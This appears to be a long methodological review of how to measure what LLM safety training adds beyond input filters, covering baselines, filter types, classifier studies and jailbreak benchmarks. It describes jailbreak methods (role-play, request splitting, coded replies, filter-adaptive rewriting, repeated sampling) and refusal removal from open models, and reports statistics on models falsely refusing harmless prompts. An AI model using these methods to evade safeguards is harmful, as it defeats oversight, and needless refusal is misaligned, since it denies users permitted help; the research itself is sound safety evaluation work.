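| Before the further training | 41% | 3% | 38 points |
| After the further training | 74% | 44% | 30 points |

A checkpoint from before the safety training should go through every later stage of the finished model's training before it is used as a baseline. For one attack, the success rate was 44% on the finished model and 41% on the original checkpoint, so the safety training would seem to have achieved nothing. Compared with a model that had the same later training but no safety training, the safety training still prevented 30 points of attack success. For the other attack, its contribution fell only from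 27 points to 25.

### Removing refusals afterwards

An outsider who has neither a helpful-only model nor an earlier checkpoint can make a baseline by removing the refusals from a released open model.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes to measure how much dangerous help open models could then give. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology. After removal, compliance reached as much as 95%, so refusals would account for a difference of up to about 90 percentage points. The requests were direct questions with no jailbreak wording, so this figure doesn't measure the share of jailbreak prompts that safety training blocks.

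Dombrowski and colleagues also checked whether removing the refusals had damaged the models. The altered models did about as well as the originals on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. The quality of their written answers to harmless trivia questions either barely changed or fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, depending on how the researchers had removed the refusals, with smaller losses in larger models. A multiple-choice test alone would not have revealed these losses. A baseline that has lost some of its ability gives less help with harmful requests than an intact model would, which makes the safety training look less effective.

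The team multiplied compliance by ability because the two can vary independently. A model that complies with 95% of dangerous requests and answers 85% of the knowledge questions correctly would score about 0.81, while one with the same accuracy that complies with 5% would score about 0.04. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 at every size, while the altered models' scores rose with size. The product is only a rough guide, since a model may answer harmless questions about a subject well but dangerous ones badly.

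Removal can also take away too few refusals or too many. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) found that it lowered refusals much less in reasoning models than in ordinary instruction-following ones, so a baseline made from a reasoning model may still refuse many requests. In two of the three models that Kissane and colleagues studied, refusals before and after chat training seemed to rely on the same internal mechanism. Removal may therefore also take away refusals that the model learned in pretraining, and the comparison would then overstate how many refusals safety training created.

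### Comparing released models

Comparing two published models, one that refuses readily and one that doesn't, is the easiest option but a risky one. Developers seldom disclose the data and methods behind their instruction-following models, so outsiders can't tell which differences in behaviour come from safety training (*Refuse without Refusal*, 2026). One such model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of harmful requests, so a model with "instruct" in its name may not refuse much. The paper's main experiments therefore start from base models.

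Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*, compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Dolphin, a third party's "unaligned" version of Llama 3 8B. They tested each model with and without a defence that acts on prompts, which gives all four conditions of the two-by-two design:

| Attack success | Dolphin | Llama 3.1 | Difference |
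|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt defence | 60% | 36% | 24 points |
| With prompt defence | 55% | 28% | 27 points |

Taken at face value, the results mean that safety training helped slightly more with the defence in place than without it. The opposite happens when a filter and a model block the same prompts. But besides filtering, this defence reworded each prompt and gave the model stricter instructions when the prompt looked risky. A model trained to be cautious may respond better to such instructions.

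The two models also come from different releases, so the gap includes every change Meta made between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, as well as whatever Dolphin's makers did. In a second experiment, on a different defence, attack success with no added defence was 52% on Dolphin and 38.5% on Llama 3.1. This puts the apparent contribution of safety training at 13.5 points, little more than half of the first figure. Wong and colleagues don't explain why the baselines changed. They set both models to give deterministic replies, so random variation in the wording is an unlikely cause. Their results are consistent with safety training helping, but leave the size of its effect very uncertain.

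Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments seem to offer a cleaner comparison. With no added safeguards, their automated search succeeded on 74% of harmful requests against Vicuna-7B and about 15% against Llama-2-chat, a gap of about 59 percentage points. Both models share a base model, Llama 2 7B, so pretraining can't explain the gap.

The 59-point difference still isn't an estimate of what safety training adds, because Vicuna is not a helpful-only model. Its developers trained it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, which include refusals. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent Vicuna the harmful requests in plain form, only 7% succeeded. In their study, "undefended" means only that they added no safeguard to the model, whatever it had already learned in training. The difference is therefore between two ways of turning the same base model into a chatbot, only one of which put much effort into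 safety.

The gap also depends on how hard the attacker tried. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a separate search against Llama-2-chat behind one of their safeguards, then sent the prompts it found to the model with the safeguard removed. These prompts succeeded 42% of the time, so 15% is well below what the same kind of attack can reach. Using 42% instead of 15% shrinks the gap from 59 points to 32.

Part of the remaining gap may come from a general reluctance to answer. Llama-2-chat refused 50% of harmless prompts written to match the harmful ones, while Vicuna refused 8%. If Llama-2-chat refused every harmless prompt that Vicuna refused, it also refused about 46% of those that Vicuna answered. Refusing attack prompts at that rate, regardless of content, would cut attack success from 74% to about 40%. By this rough calculation, general reluctance could account for 34 points of the original 59-point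 gap, and the ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones could account for the other 25.

The link between frequent refusals and strong protection in these two models did not hold across the 21 models compared in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026). The paper found almost no correlation between how often models refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). Airavata refused 41% of harmless prompts and still complied with 12% of harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11% and complied with 0.3%. An experimenter therefore needs the false refusal rate of both the trained model and the baseline to see how much of a rise in blocking comes from recognising harm.

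## Choosing the filter to compare against

How much safety training adds depends on the filter in front of the model. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, against prompts that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. With no filter, 33% of the attacks failed. Behind InjecGuard, which detected half of the prompts, the model stopped a further 17%. With OpenAI's o3 as the filter, it stopped a further 2%. Behind PromptGuard, it stopped none, because PromptGuard had already flagged every prompt.

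The model and the attack were the same each time. A claim that training helps "beyond simple filters" has no fixed meaning until someone names the filter. (Even the 17% is only an upper limit on what training added, since Xin and colleagues tested no untrained model.)

### Four kinds of filter

| Filter | What it examines | What tends to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Word list or pattern filter | Fixed strings in the prompt | The same request in other words |
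| Statistical test | How unusual the text is | Fluent attacks |
| Trained classifier | The likely meaning of the prompt | Prompts whose harm shows only in the reply |
| Classifier that also reads the reply | The prompt and the reply together | Attacks unlike those it was trained on |

Pattern filters, such as Maiorano's list of nine patterns, are the weakest of these. They are also the easiest to study, because they behave the same way whichever model they protect.

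Statistical tests look for odd text. The usual measure is perplexity, which a small language model calculates from the probability it gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of log P(token given the tokens before it))

Here n is the number of tokens. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Some automated attacks add strings of near-gibberish to a prompt, and the researchers who proposed perplexity filtering found that nearly 90% of these strings scored above 1,000. Jailbreak prompts written by people are usually fluent. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a perplexity detector on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, and it flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. The prompts scored no higher than ordinary text, so a threshold low enough to block them would also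 have blocked most harmless prompts.

Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts. They include guard models such as Llama Guard, and general models like o3 when an operator asks them to judge prompts. They can recognise a request in unfamiliar wording, so they are much harder for safety training to beat.

Some classifiers also check the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the reply against the prompt as the model writes it. Anthropic built it because attackers had found two ways past separate input and output classifiers. They could scatter a request through a long harmless text, so that it may look innocent until the model begins to answer, or get the model to reply in coded language, which may look innocent to a classifier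 that checks only the reply.

Unlike an input filter, an exchange classifier can stop a harmful reply after the model has started writing it, so the two-by-two experiment would credit training only with preventing the harmful replies that the classifier would have missed. In the latest version of Anthropic's system, the first stage is a probe that reads the internal states of the model it protects. Swapping in a helpful-only model would change those states, and the experimenter might have to retrain the probe, in which case the filter would differ between the two halves of the experiment.

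A comparison with a pattern filter is easy to run, but an operator who already has a good trained classifier learns little from knowing that safety training beats such a filter. Testing the same pair of models behind a pattern filter and then behind a trained classifier would be useful both to that operator and to one who has only the filter.

### Equal rates of false refusal

A comparison needs to specify how strict the filter is as well as which filter it is, because most filters can be made stricter. A classifier scores each prompt and blocks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless prompts.

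Suppose an operator's classifier blocks 50% of jailbreak prompts and 1% of harmless ones. Adding safety training raises the first figure to 80% and the second to 4%. The operator could instead have kept the untrained model and lowered the threshold until the classifier blocked 4% of harmless prompts:

| Setup | Harmless prompts refused | Jailbreak prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, original threshold | 1% | 50% |
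| Same classifier plus safety training | 4% | 80% |
| Classifier alone, lower threshold | 4% | 70% |

Training raises the share of jailbreak prompts blocked by 30 percentage points compared with the filter at its original threshold, but by only 10 compared with a stricter filter that has the same rate of false refusals as training. The operator could have gained the other 20 points by tightening the filter. If the stricter filter had blocked 85% of jailbreak prompts, the operator would have done better without the training.

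The same rule applies when comparing filters with each other. Xin and colleagues tested their six filters on 417 plainly harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. Three of the filters wrongly flagged 5% or 6% of the harmless requests, so their detection rates can be compared fairly. Llama Guard detected 96% of the harmful requests, OpenAI's moderation service 77% and InjecGuard 47%. o3 detected 99% but also flagged 14% of the harmless requests. PromptGuard would rank first on detection alone because it flagged every request, harmful or harmless, which would leave no harmful requests for safety training to block.

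Two filters that refuse the same share of one set of harmless prompts may refuse different shares of another. Cunningham and colleagues set both their older classifiers and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the older classifiers refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%, about half as much. Measuring rates this low also takes a lot of prompts, because a rate of 0.1% is only one refusal in a set of 1,000 harmless prompts.

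### Filters and safety-trained models in the same test

Xin and colleagues ran ten kinds of attack on seven safety-trained models and checked whether each of six filters would have detected the prompt or the reply. They conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. Including PromptGuard almost guaranteed that result. The results for o3 are better evidence, because it detected most attack prompts while passing 86% of the harmless requests.

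Most of their figures describe the filter and the model separately. For example, one automated attack on Llama 2 succeeded on 17% of requests, while OpenAI's moderation service missed 57% of the same attack's prompts and replies. The model refused many of the prompts in that 57%, so the figure doesn't mean that more than half the attacks would succeed with the filter on. Measuring what the two block together requires a count of how each prompt fared with both, which the researchers give for Mistral-7B.

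They also tested an attacker who adapts to the filter. In one attack, a language model rewrites a prompt until a judge decides that it has worked. This succeeded on 97.6% of requests against Mistral-7B without a filter, and on 28.4% with OpenAI's moderation service in place. They then changed the attack so that it continued until the reply also passed the filter. Success rose to 88.3%, and the attack took about 3.4 rounds of rewriting per request instead of 2.0. The filter now reduced the success rate by only 9 points, down from 69. An experiment whose attacks aren't adapted to the filter will therefore tend to overstate how much the filter blocks, and leave fewer successful attacks for safety training to prevent.

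In an August 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues asked how much safety comes from an added defence and how much from the model. They tested six input-side defences on six open models. The defences included the perplexity detector, several that altered, shortened or rephrased the prompt, and one that monitored whole conversations. With no added defence, four models refused all 100 single-turn jailbreak prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56, for an average compliance rate of 13.3%. The five defences tested on these prompts changed that average by less than 3 percentage points in either direction. The researchers conclude that the choice of model matters more than the choice of defence.

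That conclusion fits the average, but the results varied between models. Four models already refused every attack, so no defence could improve on them. On the other two, a defence that masks parts of the prompt and has the model fill them in cut attack success on Granite from 56% to 28% but raised it on Phi-4 from 24% to 36%. The perplexity detector results also give a rough idea of the noise. Attack success on Gemma 4 was 0% with no defence and 5% with the detector, although a filter that can only block prompts cannot make an attack succeed. Some other difference between the runs, perhaps only chance, caused the increase, so shifts of a few points are hard to interpret.

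The audit is also weaker evidence about safety training than it seems. It included no models without safety training, and when the researchers spread a request over four turns, attacks succeeded 5% to 76% of the time on the four models that had refused all the single-turn prompts.

The conversation monitor raised an alarm in 12% of the 2,526 conversations in which the attack succeeded and in 15% of the 3,474 in which it failed. Raising alarms at random would have done slightly better. The 15% covers only failed attacks, so it isn't a false refusal rate for ordinary users, although the researchers call it a false-positive rate. For most of the defences, the audit didn't measure how often ordinary users were wrongly refused.

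### A comparison of cloud platforms

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* (2025) comes closer to separating the two defences. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for protecting AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps in the filters that come with other companies' platforms. It tested three unnamed cloud platforms, running the same language model on each and setting every filter to its strictest level. The test used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked before, according to human judges.

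With the input filters off, the model itself blocked 109 of the 123 jailbreak prompts, or 89%. The input filters did as follows:

| | Jailbreak prompts blocked by input filter | Harmless prompts blocked by input filter | Harmful replies with filter and trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 (53%) | 0.1% | 5 |
| Platform 2 | 112 (91%) | 0.6% | 0 |
| Platform 3 | 114 (92%) | 13.1% | 0 |

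Platforms 2 and 3 blocked almost the same number of attacks, but Platform 3 refused over 20 times as many harmless prompts, 95 of them about mathematics. Platform 2 therefore had the better filter of the two at these settings. Platform 1 is harder to compare because its filter blocked far fewer prompts of both kinds, and Unit 42 didn't test the other two at a similarly low rate of false refusals.

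The last column allows a rough estimate of what the model added behind each filter. It dealt with all 11 prompts that got through on Platform 2, adding 9 percentage points, and all nine on Platform 3, adding 7 points. On Platform 1 it added between 37 and 43 points. This is a range because Unit 42 lists 65 blocked and 51 missed prompts for that platform, which leaves seven of the 123 unexplained. The model blocked 89% of the prompts when used alone, but added from 7 to about 40 points behind a filter, depending on which filter it was.

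These are again upper limits, since there was no untrained model for comparison. The vendor's interest is less of a worry here because Unit 42 had little to gain from reporting that the model's own training stopped most of the attacks.

### Anthropic's classifiers and the arm without them

Unlike the studies discussed so far, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) included a model without safety training. Anthropic trained classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, and used one to check prompts and another to check replies. The company then paid outside attackers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten questions in a set about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 people made a serious attempt, over more than 3,000 hours,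 and none succeeded.

Afterwards, the researchers took a random tenth of the attackers' prompts and sent them to models with different defences. In a second test, they used 5,681 jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, built from techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. They kept only prompts that had produced a harmful reply from a helpful-only model.

| Attack success | Attackers' prompts | Pre-screened prompts |
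|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% | 100%, by selection |
| Safety training, no classifiers | about 14% | 86% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% | not reported |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% | under 5% |

Safety training alone added about 2 points in the first test and 14 in the second, but it stopped a similar share of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, about one in eight in the first test and one in seven in the second. In the first test, 84% of prompts failed even against the helpful-only model, probably because attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to slip past the safeguards, so training could add at most 16 points. The one-in-seven figure may be slightly too high, because some prompts that worked once on a helpful-only model would fail on a second try.

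False refusals also affect how to read the classifiers' figures. The attackers faced prototypes that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate no company could accept in practice. A filter that refuses that much will block many attacks even if it is poor at recognizing them. The classifiers in the second test are much better evidence because Anthropic set their thresholds under limits on false refusals. These classifiers cut attack success from 86% to under 5% while raising refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

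The results show that training alone was weak against these attacks and that adding classifiers helped a great deal. But none of the configurations put a helpful-only model behind the classifiers, so we can't tell from these results how much protection Anthropic would have lost by keeping the classifiers and dropping the training.

These figures also cover only one company's models from 2024 and a narrow set of dangerous topics. Unit 42 found that a model's own refusals blocked 89% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 14% here. Much of that gap comes from the prompts, since Unit 42 used public jailbreaks that developers had had time to study, while Anthropic's set included attempts designed to beat a system with classifiers.

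Cunningham and colleagues evaluated the successor system mainly by comparing one set of classifiers with another. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the exchange classifier's rate was about half as high. With only 15 weaknesses in total, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time if the two designs were equally good.

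The two designs also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers argue that this matters little because the earlier work found that the classifiers largely determine how well the whole system resists attack. That argument may be reasonable for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't work for measuring safety training, because it assumes that differences in the models' own training have little effect.

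### Whether safety training is itself a keyword filter

Comparing safety training with a pattern filter assumes that they are different kinds of defence. A sceptic could argue that safety training mostly teaches a model to react to alarming words, which would make it another version of the filter.

False refusals give the sceptic a good deal of support. Models often refuse harmless prompts that contain alarming words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" (stop) a running Python process. Llama 2 refused more such prompts as Meta added safety data. Researchers have built test sets from these prompts, including XSTest, which is small and written by hand, and OR-Bench, which has about 80,000 prompts.

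Zhang and colleagues, who had raised refusal rates by adding one unrelated alarming word to a prompt, also checked whether the model refused because it misunderstood the prompt. They showed the altered prompts to the same model in a fresh conversation and asked which word had got in by accident. Adding the word raised refusals by 19 to 33 points even on prompts where the model could nearly always name it. They then measured how strongly each of 71,583 words pushed one model towards refusing. The resulting ranking predicted how words left out of the earlier tests would change refusals on new prompts.

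Some of the same results count against reading this as a weighted word list, though it resembles one. When the researchers added the ten most alarming words to harmless prompts, refusals rose by 37 points, and in nearly 99% of those refusals the model treated the added word as part of the request. It apparently read the word as changing what the user wanted, which a pattern filter can't do. The word rankings also varied between models, with correlations to the first model's ranking of 0.36 to 0.76, so a list taken from one model would be a poor substitute for another's training.

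Other evidence suggests more clearly that refusals depend on a prompt's meaning. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that the refusal rate for plainly harmful prompts stayed at 100% when they contained no alarming words. Harmless prompts with alarming words were refused 59% of the time, against 8% for ordinary harmless prompts. If refusals depended only on a word list, the harmful prompts without those words would have got through. Unit 42's results suggest the same, since most of the jailbreak prompts its input filters missed disguised the request as role-play, and the model still avoided giving harmful help with nearly all of them.

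Trained classifiers also react to alarming words. Xin and colleagues found that filters flagged a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has developed over recent decades, even though these filters are language models that do much more than match strings. A defence that reacts to alarming words may therefore be capable of more than that.

This evidence suggests that safety-trained models respond to both words and meaning, and that the response to words is clearest in false refusals. An experimenter can measure how much of a particular model's blocking a word list could reproduce. A fair comparison would use a strong word list, built from the same kind of data as the safety training and set to the same rate of false refusal. If the list blocked as many jailbreak prompts as the trained model, the sceptic would be right about that model and that attack suite. Comparing the model with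 a short list of famous jailbreak phrases can't settle the question either way.

### Working out which layer failed in a closed system

Outsiders can't switch off the filters around a commercial model. In February 2026, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju proposed the Four-Checkpoint Framework as a way around this. It divides a system's defences into four checkpoints by where they act (on the prompt or the reply) and what they respond to (literal wording or intent).

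The researchers wrote 13 ways of rewording a harmful request, each meant to get past one checkpoint. Disguised spelling, for instance, targets literal checks on the prompt, and a claim of legitimate purpose targets checks on its intent. If a system refuses the plain request but answers the reworded one, they infer that the targeted checkpoint failed. They applied the rewordings to 81 harmful requests and tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main score gives partial credit to an attack that obtains only some of the harmful information:

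| Target of the rewording | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Prompt, literal wording | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Prompt, intent | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Reply, literal wording | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Reply, intent | 82% | 80% | 78% |

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that checks on the prompt's literal wording are the strongest defence and checks on the reply the weakest. The table gives stronger support to a simpler claim, that changing the apparent purpose of a request worked far better than changing its spelling. Inferring from this how strong a particular layer is requires several more assumptions.

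One assumption is that the checkpoints are separate parts of the system. The researchers call their scheme a useful abstraction, not a description of how the systems are built. Safety training affects both how a model reads the prompt and how it writes the reply, so a single change in training could change all four rows.

The comparison also assumes that each rewording tests only its own checkpoint, but the rewordings aimed at the reply also claimed a legitimate purpose, so they attacked the check on the prompt's intent too. Claude's score rose from 45% with such a claim to 51% when the rewording also targeted the literal wording of the reply. Only the extra 6 points could reflect a failure at the later checkpoint, and even they may not, because the prompts differed in other ways.

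The results for disguised spelling show why the labels can mislead. If a word list had been blocking the plain requests, disguising the words should have helped the attacker. Instead, it lowered the score on all three systems, including from 21% to 15% on Gemini. Claude sometimes replied that it could see what the user was trying to do and then refused. Such replies almost certainly come from the model, not from a filter with a stock message. At least in those cases, the refusals that the framework records as a strong literal check on the prompt probably came from safety training responding to meaning.

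The scoring also adds some doubt. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies but was also one of the systems tested. It agreed with a human check on 91 of 100 replies. The rewordings aimed at the intent of the reply asked for defensive information on the same subject, and the developers may have meant to allow some of the answers. A high score on these rewordings could therefore reflect a permissive policy as much as a failed defence.

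The framework is a reasonable way for an outsider to find which kinds of rewording a system handles badly. It can't show how much of the blocking comes from the filter and how much from training, because either could produce the same pattern of refusals. Researchers could test how reliable its inferences are by applying it to an open model with known filters, then switching off each filter to check whether the framework had identified the right one.

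## Choosing the attack prompts

In the worked example, safety training added 41 percentage points to the filter's block rate on a set of 1,000 jailbreak prompts. A different set could have given a very different figure with the same filter and model. A block rate applies only to the population of attacks that the prompts represent, so an experimenter has to say what that population is.

### The threat model

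*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares attack success rates to survival rates in a drug trial. A trial's survival rate matters because it estimates survival among future patients. Nobody would compare two drugs using two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other. An attack success rate is also an estimate, but researchers often don't say what it estimates.

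The paper's remedy is a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

- The success criterion, s, settles whether a reply to a given request counts as undesirable behaviour. It is an ideal ruling, such as an expert's reading of company policy, and the judge in an experiment is an imperfect substitute for it.
- The goal distribution, D, describes how likely each harmful request is to come up.
- The conditions, C, cover what the attacker knows and can do, including the number of tries and whether the attacker can develop the attack on the target model itself.

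Together these define the quantity that the experiment estimates:

α = probability that an attack meets criterion s, for a request drawn from D, under conditions C

The block rate estimates 1 − α. A bank with a customer chatbot might care mostly about requests for help with fraud, from people who get a few tries and can't see the filter's patterns. A developer who releases a model publicly for download has to consider a much wider range of requests and unlimited tries. The same model could have an accurate block rate that is high for the bank and another that is low for the developer.

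Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates can be compared only if the quantities behind them are comparable and the test measures those quantities accurately. All four combinations of filter and training in a two-by-two experiment therefore need the same success criterion, mix of requests and number of tries.

### Five groups of prompts

Measuring what safety training adds beyond an input filter requires both attack prompts that the filter blocks and prompts that it misses. Three other groups of prompts help interpret the results.

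| Group | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Whether the model refuses when nothing disguises the request |
| Attacks the filter recognises | How far training duplicates the filter |
| Attacks the filter misses | What training adds behind the filter |
| Harmless look-alikes | How much of the blocking is general reluctance |
| Positive controls | Whether the experiment can detect a block at all |

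Plain requests are the baseline for all the other prompts. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, notes that testers can judge whether a jailbreak worked only if they start from prompts that models refuse. If a model already answers the plain request, the jailbreak has no refusal to overcome.

Each defence needs its own positive control. For a pattern filter, this can be a prompt that contains wording on the filter's list, and for the model, a request it has refused in several earlier runs. If the experiment doesn't record these as blocks, something is wrong with the setup or the scoring. The block rate should exclude the controls, because the experimenter picked them for their known result.

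Harmless look-alikes share the subject or the wording of the harmful prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that scores models on harmful requests and on harmless ones about the same type of harm. The index combines the rates for the two kinds of request into one score that gives more weight to refusals, which may suit someone choosing a model. But an experimenter measuring the effect of training should report the rates separately, because a single score can hide a rise in false refusals.

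For its index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open models without safety classifiers. A difference between a closed model and an open one could therefore come from filters as well as training.

### How the mix can decide the result

Let w be the share of the suite that the filter blocks. Let t and n be the block rates of the trained and untrained models on the remaining prompts. Then

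added contribution = (1 − w) × (t − n)

In the worked example, w is 20%, t is 56% and n is 5%, which gives 41 points. Now suppose the experimenter keeps the same filter and models, and each model keeps the same refusal rate within each group of attacks, but the mix changes:

| Share of suite the filter recognises | Filter alone adds | Training alone adds | Training adds behind the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
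| 0% | 0 points | 51 points | 51 points |
| 20% | 19 points | 55 points | 41 points |
| 90% | 86 points | 68 points | 5 points |

A suite made mostly of known attack phrases makes the filter look excellent and the training almost redundant. When the prompts are written to evade the filter, only the training can block them. In the last row, training appears to add almost nothing to the filter, even though training alone is more effective there than in any other row.

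The best protection against this is to report each group separately, so that readers can weight the results by the mix of attacks they expect. An operator who estimates from its logs that the filter would recognise half of all attacks can work out that training would add about 26 points.

If the same person writes the filter and the attack prompts, the share of prompts the filter recognises mostly reflects that person's choices. Taking the prompts from a source chosen before anyone wrote the filter avoids this problem, but public sources have other problems.

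### What the common test sets contain

Many experiments take their harmful requests from a few public sets. AdvBench, from 2023, has 520 requests. HarmBench followed in 2024 as a standard way to compare automated attacks and models' refusals. JailbreakBench, from the same year, has fixed requests and threat models and publishes the attack prompts so that results can be reproduced. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports that more than 5,700 papers cite AdvBench, HarmBench or one of the main sets derived from them.

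Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% of the requests in AdvBench were nearly identical to another request in the set. When they kept one request from each group of close matches, only 207 of the 520 remained, while the same check removed none of HarmBench's 200 standard requests. A defence that blocks one request will probably block 20 near-copies of it too, so repetition can inflate a block rate and make it look more precise than it is.

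They also found that AdvBench and HarmBench both rely heavily on alarming language, such as "without getting caught", which real attackers would seldom use. When they had a language model remove this language from the requests but keep the harmful aim, average attack success across ten models rose from 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from 11% to 79% on HarmBench. They conclude that models refuse largely because of the alarming language.

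The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the words, because the rewriting also moved some requests from the real world into invented settings such as a game, which is itself a familiar kind of jailbreak. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, removing alarming words made no difference to refusals of plainly harmful prompts, so the change of setting and the less explicit intent probably caused much of the effect here. The results do show that a high block rate on the original requests is weak evidence of a high block rate on disguised ones.

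Alarming language also makes prompts easier for an input filter to catch. A word list built from AdvBench's most common phrases would probably block much of AdvBench, leaving few prompts for measuring what safety training adds.

Some supposedly harmful requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that other researchers had written to compare jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 uses that AI companies forbid. Without any jailbreak, models had answered 31% to 52% of the prompts overall, and over 80% in some categories. One prompt in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

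The ten prompts about political activities were checked against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for only one prompt. Seven were borderline, and answering the other two clearly would not have broken it. Several asked only whether the model could do something forbidden. This count covers only one of the 16 categories, so it doesn't give the share of unsuitable prompts in the whole set.

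Harmless questions in the attack suite make safety training look less effective than it is. Trained and untrained models will both answer a harmless question, and a judge that treats the question as harmful will record both answers as successful attacks. If harmless questions made up 30% of the suite, a true training contribution of 55 points would be measured as about 39.

### Comparing scores with and without attack

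Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe the October 2026 version of a test that belongs to MLCommons' AILuminate series. It sends each model 264 harmful requests in plain form and then again in jailbreak prompts. The main result is the difference between the two:

resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

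Across eight open models, attacks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.1% to 18.7%, a gap of 7.6 points. In an earlier version of the benchmark, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of 39 systems received a lower grade under attack, and the average gap for text systems was 19.8 points. The two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the smaller gap in the new one doesn't show that models have become safer.

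The kind of attack made a large difference. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe replies 36% of the time, and attacks that place the request inside a structured format did so 33% of the time. Encodings, small changes to the text and direct commands to override the rules produced them only 12% to 15% of the time, barely above the 11% for plain requests. Pattern filters recognise override commands more easily than most other attacks, so a filter that stops them may block many prompts while preventing little harm, at least with models like these.

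Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to understand the altered prompts, the judge may have failed to understand the replies, or the models may have recognised the jailbreak, but their results can't distinguish between these explanations. A model could also learn to refuse jailbreak wording whatever the request, as Claude v1.3 seems to have done with role play. Putting harmless requests into the same jailbreak wording would test for this.

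The resilience gap doesn't measure how much safety training adds. A helpful-only model would answer almost everything with or without a jailbreak, so its gap would be close to zero and it would look resilient. To estimate what safety training adds, an experimenter would have to run both halves of the benchmark on a model with safety training and on the same model without it.

The choice of requests also affects the gap. The researchers first tried about 12,000 requests on 12 models. They kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely, ranked them by how many models had responded safely, and had two reviewers choose from the top of each list. Most models refuse the chosen requests, but the requests can still produce harmful replies, so a jailbreak has plenty of room to have an effect. The chosen requests are not a random sample of what attackers ask for.

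MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret, partly because developers could train models on published ones and raise their scores without making the models harder to attack in general. The same concern applies to filters, since anyone can copy phrases from a published suite into a word list.

### One try or many

The number of tries is one of the conditions in a threat model, and it can matter more than the attack itself. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

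probability of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

Published comparisons don't always account for how many attempts each method gets. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss one in which a new method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new method produced 392 replies to each request and counted only the most promising, while the older method produced one. With 392 replies, even a 1% chance per reply would give a 98% chance of at least one success.

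They then tested repetition without any jailbreak by sending the same 160 requests unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The researchers who wrote the requests had reported 31% with a single try. The best jailbreak in that earlier comparison reached 88% with about 50 tries, although the judges differed slightly. A sophisticated jailbreak may therefore do little better than sending the same request repeatedly.

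The 83% figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to 2.0, far above normal settings. In addition, some of the requests broke no policy, so answering them is not a failure of safety training.

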